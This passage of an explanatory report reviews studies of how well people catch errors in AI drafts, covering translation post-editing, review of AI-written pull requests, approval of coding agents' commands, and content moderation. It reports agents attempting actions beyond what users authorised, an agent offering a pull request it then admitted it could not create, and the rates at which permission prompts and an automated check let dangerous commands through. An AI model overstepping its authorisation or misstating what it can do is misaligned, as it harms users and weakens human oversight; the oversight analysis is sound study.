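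The study reports 80 errors out of 128 for ordinary post-editing, but 128 is the total for all four ways of working it compared. Each translator did two texts in each way, so ordinary post-editing gave only 32 chances to correct a planted error. At the same rate of 62.5%, the count would be 20. With so few chances, the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

These translators still improved the drafts a lot. Another professional scored the drafts and the finished translations out of 100. Across the four ways of working, the average score rose from 66 to 84 for news and from 71 to 87 for medical texts. A stronger model would leave less room for improvement.

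Students correcting ChatGPT's work improved it much less. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) asked 20 Spanish students each to generate a translation of a 127-word German news story about inflation with ChatGPT-4.5 and then correct it. The researchers found 67 errors in the drafts. The students corrected 37 of them, left 23 and replaced 7 with different errors. They also introduced 28 errors into passages that had been correct. The finished translations therefore contained 58 errors, nine fewer than the drafts.

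The students corrected ten errors in economic terms and left seven, but corrected only three errors of tense and left nine. Mihalache and Varela Salinas suggest that fluent text hides problems of meaning. The students' German was also weaker than their course required, so some may not have known enough German to recognise a mistake.

All of the recorded errors came from 12 students. The researchers recorded no errors for the other eight, not even corrected ones, which would mean that ChatGPT gave each of them a flawless draft. That is hard to believe, because the other 12 drafts averaged more than five errors each. Mihalache and Varela Salinas did not interview the eight, but acknowledge that these students may have engaged too little with the task.

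Yamada's finding that better drafts lead to better final texts probably holds for language models too, at least when the drafts improve by a lot. It is unclear whether translators also catch a smaller share of the errors. The students corrected 55% of ChatGPT's errors, compared with 68% in Yamada's neural draft, but the languages and the kinds of error counted were different. The professionals' rate rose from 44% with neural drafts to 62.5% with a language model's, but the planted errors were different too.

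As drafts improve, their remaining errors also tend to be harder to spot, so a falling catch rate would not by itself show that people were reading less carefully. None of these experiments planted the same errors in a rough draft and a fluent one, which would have avoided this problem.

### The time translators take

Time limits don't explain most of the missed errors in these experiments. Yamada's students had a week for an assignment that included the post-editing, and van Tellingen and colleagues set no limit. Commercial translators are under more time pressure, and an agency's records show how fast they work.

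*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) covers 90 million words that 879 people worked on for the agency TranslateMedia between January 2019 and June 2021. Translators aimed for the same quality whether they corrected a neural machine translation, which is called post-editing, or translated from scratch. Post-editing was 66% faster on average. Terribile calls this a 66% time saving, but getting through 66% more words an hour means spending about 40% less time on each word.

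The time saved also varied widely between language pairs. Post-editing was 130% faster than translating from scratch for French into English, but 7% slower for English into Swedish. For English into Polish it was 18% faster on average, but only because of a few very fast jobs, some of which were probably recording errors. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editing was slightly slower. The agency chose which texts to post-edit and may have picked easier ones.

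The agency deleted any period of more than two minutes in which a translator did nothing in the software. This removed coffee breaks, but also longer searches for the right medical term. A translator who spent ten minutes looking up a doubtful term could therefore appear as fast as one who accepted it without checking.

At TranslateMedia, a second translator revised every text. The revisers were 38% faster with post-edited texts than with human translations, although the agency asked for the same standard and paid them the same for both. Terribile says the post-edited texts may have been better or easier, or the revisers may have thought of post-editing as inferior work and taken less care. The records contain no count of missed errors, so they can't show which explanation is right.

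Some revisers had little time to do more than read. A quarter of the revision jobs on post-edited texts went faster than about 5,540 words an hour. Terribile cites ordinary reading speeds of 200 to 330 words a minute. At 200 words a minute, a person who read the original and the translation once each would cover 6,000 words an hour without making any changes.

Many agencies may not have a second check. According to Terribile, the international standards name revision as a key step for human translation but not for post-editing. Without a reviser, the post-editor is the last person to compare the translation with the original before a client uses it.

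### Pay that follows the edits

Agencies usually pay for translation by the word, so a freelancer who works faster earns more per hour. Some agencies also adjust the rate for post-editing to the amount of correction. They can do this in advance, by offering less per word for drafts they expect to need few changes, or afterwards, by measuring the edit distance.

Terribile found that edit distance was a poor basis for pay because it only loosely matched the time translators took. On a scale where −1 would mean that speed always fell as edits rose, the correlation was −0.37 for edits to the machine's text and −0.19 when the count also included passages reused from earlier translations. A translator may spend several minutes checking a sentence that needs no changes.

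Paying translators per edit becomes a larger problem as drafts improve. In a hypothetical example, a translator earns one unit for each word changed, checking a 1,000-word draft takes 30 minutes, and each change takes another six seconds.

| Words changed | Total time | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 55 minutes | 250 | 273 |
| 80 | 38 minutes | 80 | 126 |

The better draft saves 17 minutes but cuts the translator's hourly pay by more than half. To earn as much per hour as before, the translator would have to finish the better draft in under 18 minutes. Making the 80 changes takes eight minutes, which leaves less than ten for checking instead of 30. The translator could also make unnecessary changes, since these pay the same as corrections.

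An agency could avoid this by paying a fixed amount for checking the text and extra for corrections. The pay for corrections could then fall as drafts improved, while the pay for checking stayed the same. A fixed payment wouldn't guarantee careful work, but careful translators would no longer lose pay for every sentence they found correct.

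## Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote any of it, so researchers can compare how people check AI drafts and human drafts on the same project. Programmers usually review each pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before someone merges it into the software. A reviewer sees which lines the change adds and removes, comments on them, and then approves the change or asks for revisions. Some programmers also approve an AI agent's individual commands while it works, but they check the finished draft in the pull request.

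### Review before AI

Automated tests catch many faults before anyone reads a change, so a reviewer's main task is to find the rest. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* gives examples such as a missing permission check in code that no test reaches, or a new function that repeats an existing one. Reviewers also try to understand the change, because they may have to maintain it later. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort reviewers' opening comments by purpose. When people reviewed human-written code, about half of these comments suggested improvements, and 31% asked what the author meant or why they had done something.

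Much of this review was brief. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. LGTM stands for "looks good to me", and an "LGTM smell" is a sign that a review was superficial. The researchers read a sample of reviews and found this problem 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in reviews with them. Pull requests reviewed without comments also tended to receive more changes after approval, which the reviewer may never have seen. But the study found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the related issues, so it did not show that approving without comment led to more failed fixes.

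Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* reports a similar pattern in pull requests merged from January 2023 onward. Reviewers approved 46% of them without comment and used fewer than three words on another 19%, most often a version of "LGTM", a thumbs-up or "thank you". Graphite sells code-review tools, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary review is poor. Reviewers can also read code carefully and approve it without comment.

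Earlier research links weak review to worse software. Doğan summarises a study by McIntosh and colleagues of three open-source projects, in which changes with little review participation were more likely to have defects after release. Thompson and Wagner found a similar pattern for later issues and security bugs in 3,126 GitHub projects. Neither result proves that review prevented the defects, because projects that review more carefully may also test more carefully.

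Reviewers had limited time even then. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that open-source developers said they spent 6.4 hours a week on review, and that a study at Google found developers there spent 3.2 hours. The median time to approval at Google was under four hours, and a change could have spent most of that time waiting for someone to open it.

### Who reviews AI-written pull requests

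Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied pull requests in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, 61.4% had no recorded review. To judge whether AI-written requests get less human checking, a fair comparison has to use human-written requests from the same projects, or repositories. Duma and colleagues compared the two in the repositories where their sample contained both. The percentages in the table are shares of all the pull requests in each column.

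| | AI-written, all repositories | AI-written, same repositories | Human-written, same repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 20,621 (61.4%) | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| Only AI reviewers | 7,625 (22.7%) | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| Only human reviewers | 1,316 (3.9%) | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
| Both | 4,034 (12.0%) | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |

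Within the same repositories, AI-written requests were slightly less likely to go unreviewed. At least one person took part in reviewing 30.1% of AI-written requests (2,896 of 9,616) and 30.8% of human-written ones (1,718 of 5,574). These percentages are the sums of the last two rows.

The 61.4% comes mostly from the other repositories. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves 23,980 AI-written requests, of which 17,840, or 74.4%, had no recorded review. People helped review 10.2% of the 23,980. Some of these repositories may each have a single owner who merges everything without a reviewer. Since the sample contains no human-written requests from these repositories, we can't tell whether their owners treat AI's work differently from anyone else's.

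However, people reviewed AI-written code differently. Among requests with a recorded review, people alone reviewed 8.1% of the AI-written ones (552 of 6,835), compared with 25.2% of the human-written ones (920 of 3,650). Instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, made up 25.9% of human comments on AI-written requests, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

The counts also give a rough measure of review depth. Excluding instructions to agents and commands to other automated tools, people left 4,164 comments on the 2,896 AI-written requests they helped review, or 1.4 each, and 4,128 on the 1,718 human-written ones, or 2.4 each. People seem to review AI-written requests less deeply, but part of the gap may come from how Duma and colleagues classify comments. An excluded instruction to an agent can be a request to fix a fault the reviewer found. The remaining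 comments also include short messages such as "done" and "thanks", which are often a human author's replies, while an agent's replies count as AI comments and are left out of these totals.

The researchers counted a pull request approved without comment as unreviewed, because they could not tell whether anyone had read it. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. If agents mostly wrote small, routine changes, equal participation could mean that reviewers treated AI's work with extra caution.

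### What happens before a merge

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) is a manual analysis of 717 AI-written pull requests, all with at least one human comment. Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that review had changed the code. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer changed the code directly. The record was too unclear to classify the other 5.5%.

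The average combines agents with very different results. Review changed the code in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex may have written better code or received easier tasks, or the projects using it may have had looser rules. As with edits to clinical notes, the number of revisions doesn't show which explanation is right.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a more recent but small dataset from a little-known publisher, covers 230 AI-written pull requests that developers merged in May and early June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for Codex and 4.3 hours for Cursor, another coding tool. Eleven minutes can be enough to read a short change, and the developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code before the pull request existed.

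### What reviewers write about AI code

Zhong and colleagues measured the length of 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations that began with a person reviewing AI-written code averaged about 1.97 comments, 11.8% more than the 1.76 in those that began with a person reviewing human-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) began with a person reviewing AI-written code.

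A longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean a more careful review, because the count includes the agent's replies and some exchanges are long because the agent is unhelpful. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent said it would create one, then admitted that it could not, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. The study also leaves out changes on which nobody commented, so it can't show whether people skip reviewing AI-written code more often.

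Zhong and colleagues report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related change without any exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. But about two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued with a reply from the agent, so they could not count towards the 17.5%. Of the third that ended before the agent replied, about half led to a change, much the same as for human-written code. The gap therefore doesn't mean that reviewers of AI code were less than half as effective.

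Reviewers also asked fewer questions about AI-written code. They tried to understand the code in 17% of their opening comments, compared with 31% for human-written code. They gave a suggestion without a question or a criticism in 32.6% of opening comments on AI-written code, compared with 11.7% for human-written code. This fits Duma and colleagues' finding that reviewers often give agents instructions. Telling an agent what to do instead of asking for its reasons may be sensible, but reviewers who ask fewer questions may learn less about code they will have to maintain.

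Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for a fault that reviewers might overlook. Agents sometimes write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. If the shared logic later turns out to be wrong, a programmer may fix one copy and miss the other. To measure this, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, or vector, so that functions with similar purposes have similar vectors. A pull request's redundancy score is the closest match between any new function *f* and any existing function *g*:

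redundancy = max cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*))

Here **v** is a function's vector and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.287 for AI-written requests and 0.153 for human-written ones. Yet when a second model classified the emotions in reviewers' comments, those on AI-written requests showed less anger and disgust and more joy and neutral language. Huang and colleagues suggest that the AI-written code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant.

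The evidence for that explanation is thin. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in one project, while the emotion data come from 3,858 across many Python projects. Huang and colleagues did not test whether reviewers missed the duplicates, or whether those who wrote pleasant comments missed more. Reviewers may also see less point in being angry at software. GitHub's guide cites the study as finding that reviewers feel better about approving AI-written code, but the study measured the tone of their comments, not how they felt about approving the code.

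### Trust and the cost of checking

Reviewers say they trust AI-written code less than human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving one. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

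Respondents also wanted different evidence for AI-written code. Reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough for 55.2%, compared with 28.5% for human-written code, and fewer were satisfied by the extent of the tests. This makes sense, because an agent that misunderstands a task can carry the misunderstanding into both the code and its tests.

If reviewers acted on these answers, people should take part in reviewing AI-written requests more often than human-written ones, but Duma and colleagues found no such difference. The survey and the repositories cover different people, and some extra checking, such as running the code on one's own computer, may leave no record. Respondents may also have described how they think they should review. The developers in METR's trial misjudged how much time AI saved them, and reviewers could be equally wrong about their own caution.

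*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper based on a survey of the same size, examines who does the extra work. An agent makes it easy to produce a pull request, but someone still has to work out what the change is for, whether it works and who will maintain it. If the submitter hasn't done this, the reviewer must. Rahman and colleagues call this burden "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can have a lot of reviewability debt if it lacks an explanation or evidence of testing.

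The burden on reviewers also distorts measurements of time saved. Suppose a developer saves 60 minutes by submitting an agent's code without checking it, and a reviewer then needs 50 minutes instead of 20 to understand it. The developer records an hour saved, but the team has saved only 30 minutes. If three reviewers each need the extra 30 minutes, the team loses 30 minutes overall.

Open-source projects have started to push some of this work back to contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Respondents to the survey were similarly willing to review AI-written code if it came with a clear purpose, a limited scope and a person who would take responsibility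 for it.

### What company records show

Public repositories are a poor guide to code review inside companies. A company can require approval before every merge, and colleagues can discuss a change in person or in a private chat, leaving no record on GitHub. Companies also pay their reviewers, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers who can ignore a stranger's request.

It is also harder to tell which code AI wrote. Duma and colleagues could identify requests that came from an agent, but employees often submit an agent's work from their own accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji leads a team of three engineers. He linked 657 of 786 merged pull requests to AI agents, but only 229 of them carried an explicit marker.

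The start-up also shows why an approval isn't proof that a person reviewed the code. From 3 to 16 October 2026, developers and agents merged 263 changes into the main version of the software, not counting routine updates by a bot. Every change had passed the required tests and had an approval from an account other than its author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. In some cases the agent was passing on his decision, and in others he had left the decision to it. He kept no record of which was which, so the 71 can't be taken as a count of changes that nobody looked at.

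Manji asked the other two engineers how they reviewed. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff is the list of changed lines). This engineer had AI agents read the code and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated check. These answers describe work that a count of comments would miss, though two employees answering their manager's questions can't represent the industry.

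The largest set of company figures comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Faros sells software that measures developers' work, and the report recommends that kind of monitoring. The report used records from 22,000 developers over about two years and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two highest. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the figures mostly describe people submitting code they wrote with AI.

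| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Comments per pull request | +25% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Production incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

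Faros calls the 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges its most urgent finding about code before release, but does not give the starting level. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to the number of unreviewed merges or their share of all merges. If it is the number, the share rose by only about 13%, because developers were also merging 16.2% more changes (1.313/1.162 = 1.13). A team that used to merge 10% of its changes without review would then merge 11.3% that way.

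Faros takes its review times from the systems teams use to track tasks, which record how long a task stays at the review stage. A request that sits untouched over a weekend adds two days, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers read for more than five times as long. The rise in comments per request is weak evidence of deeper reading, because it includes comments by AI reviewers, which had grown from nothing to cover 25% of pull requests. The requests were also larger, so comments per changed line fell by roughly 17% (1.25/1.513 = 0.83).

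The defect figures need similar care. Bugs per pull request rose less than pull request size, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. The increase in incidents, which are failures in software already in use, is harder to believe. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% while incidents per pull request more than tripled. Both can be true of the same teams only if they merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before, but merges per developer went up. The two figures probably come from different teams, or from averages distorted by a few extreme cases.

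Faros also reports only statistically significant correlations and has no comparison group that kept its AI use low. Layoffs, new products or other events during the two years could have affected both review and defects. The report is reasonable evidence that code changes got larger and waited longer for review, but poor evidence that weaker review caused more incidents.

### More code for the same reviewers

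If each developer merges 16.2% more pull requests and each request is 51.3% larger, the team would have about 76% more changed lines to review per developer (1.162 × 1.513 = 1.76). A developer who spent 3.2 hours a week on review, as developers at Google did, would need 5.6 hours to give each line the same attention. Most of the increase comes from the size of the changes, so counting only pull requests would understate it.

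GitHub's guide suggests a ten-minute routine for reviewing a pull request written by AI. A reviewer could complete it 19 times in 3.2 hours. If 38 requests arrived, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each, leave half unread, or work twice as long. GitHub, which sells a coding agent, writes that the amount of code has grown much faster than people's capacity to review it, but gives no figures for that capacity.

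At some companies, the number of merged code changes is growing much faster than it is for the teams in Faros' data. Anthropic reports that the number it merges each day has grown more than tenfold. According to Manji, the company now merges over 30,000 a day, and its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that people still review critical changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but that the team increasingly leaves the less critical outer parts to automated review. Anthropic has deliberately reduced the amount of human review per change, which may be sensible if it can tell in advance which changes are critical.

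The evidence fits a growing workload better than a general loss of care with AI-written code. In public repositories, people take part in reviewing AI-written and human-written requests at nearly the same rate, and silent approval was already common before AI. In Faros' data, the wait for a first review more than doubled, which is consistent with work arriving faster than people can check it. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If larger changes are also more complex, AI could cause reviewers to miss more faults even if they trust its code no more than a colleague's.

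A heavier workload can make review shallower. Fewer comments per changed line and more unreviewed merges suggest that this has happened in some companies, though neither measures what share of defects reviewers catch. At Manji's start-up, reviewers objected more often as volume grew. After the team began enforcing its approval rule in late September, weekly merges rose from 45 to 129, and the share on which reviewers requested revisions rose from 2.7% to 5.2%. The rule probably explains much of the rise in revision requests, because most of the earlier merges had no approval.

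A company could test whether workload is the main reason reviewers miss faults by placing known faults in pull requests and comparing how many the same reviewers catch on quiet and busy days. If they catch many more on quiet days, hiring more reviewers or limiting the size of changes should help. If they miss just as many on quiet days, the company would have to look for another cause, such as reviewers not knowing the code well enough.

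## Approving the actions of coding agents

Anthropic has run a similar test on a smaller decision than approving a pull request, which is approving a single action by a coding agent. A coding agent runs commands on the user's computer, for example to install a library or delete old files. A permission prompt pauses the agent before it runs a command so that the user can approve or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

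Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace approving the agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Here the draft is a proposed command, and the catch rate is the share of dangerous commands that the user refuses. The acceptance rate is the share of prompts that users approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93%, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. Even a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of prompts if one command in a thousand is dangerous.

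### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, in which a second AI model reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

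This is unusually direct evidence about human review. Anthropic knew which command was dangerous, so it could measure how often testers caught a known error, which was 13.6% of the time. Most of the studies of clinical notes and code lack such a measure. With this many testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the figure by more than about two percentage points. The testers also didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Each saw only one planted command, so errors were probably much rarer than in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

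Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed. The remaining figures in this table follow from the totals.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Using the testers and the check together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the check caught alone.

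Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automation complacency would produce this pattern, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic does not say that it assigned session length at random. Testers who read each prompt get through fewer in a given time, so those who reached 50 may have been reading less carefully from the start. A better test would give everyone the same number of prompts and place the dangerous one at random. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

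### How far the result applies

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 82% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command on a machine they thought was disposable may have acted reasonably. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

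Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that figure, we can't tell whether they struggled to recognise danger or approved almost everything. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that stops less often can do more work. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests. But the keenest users may have adopted it first, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the extra code, which someone also has to review.

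Two independent experiments found higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

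| Experiment | People | Requests to refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |

People caught more when bad requests were common, as the rare-target effect predicts, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Participants in the two smaller experiments only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were also taking part in a coding study. Yan described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. Some of Yan's participants may have welcomed the extra actions, since 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

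Hossain and colleagues also show how much time better review would take. Their fullest prompt repeated the user's restriction and explained how the request related to the agent's earlier steps. People took a median of 33 seconds to answer it, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, and people catch the same shares as in the experiment, answering a thousand of the fuller prompts would take an extra 4.7 hours and stop about 0.3 more dangerous commands, or one for every 15 extra hours. That is a good use of time if the command would wipe a company's database, but not if it would delete a scratch file. Stopping each one would probably take longer in practice, because people may catch a smaller share of dangerous commands when they are that rare.

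### How developers say they handle prompts

Surveys suggest that many working developers pay limited attention to approval prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% had become less careful over time and 21% approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested that people don't care which commands the AI uses because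 they know what final result they want.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of developers said they adjusted to risk by checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. But Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Some of these developers may rely on other protections, such as isolated environments, but this is not the pattern we would expect if developers adjusted sensibly to the stakes.

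Approval prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a script looks routine whatever the script does. The reports don't show how many dangerous commands users stopped, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

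### Plans and interruptions

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users who know what they want built can judge a plan more easily than a command. But they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and plans may need changing far more often than commands are dangerous, so the 39% rate doesn't show that users catch most of the errors in plans. Felder and colleagues interviewed some practitioners who only skimmed them.

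Experienced users also seem to supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

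This is plausible, and 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But people interrupt mostly to steer the work. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the second was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption may also come too late to stop a deletion, which can finish before anyone has read the command.

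The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, though many of those turns may have needed no intervention.

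### Making the automated check the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

The case for the change depends on what it replaces. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the check adds protection for those users. It should also help people who approve prompts without reading them. At the rates in the tester study, 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands would get past a person and 110 would get past the check. Agents may attempt more dangerous commands if they work longer without supervision, but they would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before more got past the check than would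 have got past a person.

Someone who reads every command and catches more than 89% of the dangerous ones would be worse off relying on the check. In its earlier article, Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for such users. It had tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than the user had authorised, and the check missed 17%. That sample is too small to show whether the true rate differs from the 11% in the later study. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. A false alarm usually does little harm, because Claude can try another approach.

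Anthropic also offers evidence from real use, but it is hard to interpret. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Across all sessions, such harm would be more common with the automated check if those sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as sessions with manual approval. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks.

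Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check protects against malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

An automated check can also pass doubtful cases to a person, but fewer prompts don't guarantee that people will read them more carefully. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the required actions itself, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They refused 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% among participants who saw all 18 prompts.

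The new default is therefore a reasonable response to weak human review of routine commands, although most of the evidence for it comes from the company that sells the tool. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Turning the prompts back on is unlikely to be enough, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that they saw in a prompt. Users would also need time to read each command and enough information to judge what it will do.

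## Content moderation under time quotas

Content moderators also approve or reject one item after another, but their employers often set a daily quota. They judge posts that software or users have flagged as possibly breaking a platform's rules. When the software suggests a decision, that suggestion is the draft, and the catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the moderator corrects.

### How posts reach a moderator

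*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) describes the usual workflow. Software scans posts and immediately removes those it confidently identifies as violations. Trained reviewers judge the other flagged posts, along with users' reports and appeals. In theory this leaves reviewers more time for difficult decisions, but *Inside content moderation* (2025), an explainer from the German research institute HIIG, warns that it doesn't always do so.

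The share of posts that human moderators review varies widely between platforms. *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on protecting moderators from hateful text, cites a report by X in which software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech. On Bluesky, labels for nudity, self-harm and graphic images usually appear within seconds of posting, which *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) takes as a sign of automation. Neither finding shows how carefully moderators look at the posts they review.

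Software can also decide the order in which moderators see posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated moderators working down a list of tweets, ranked by how hateful they seem and how much attention they get in their first ten minutes. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce people's exposure to hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. The staffing platforms report was too low to deal with most hateful posts. Moderators can't correct the ranking of a post they never reach, so a catch rate based only on reviewed posts would overstate how well the whole system works.

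### Nineteen seconds per item

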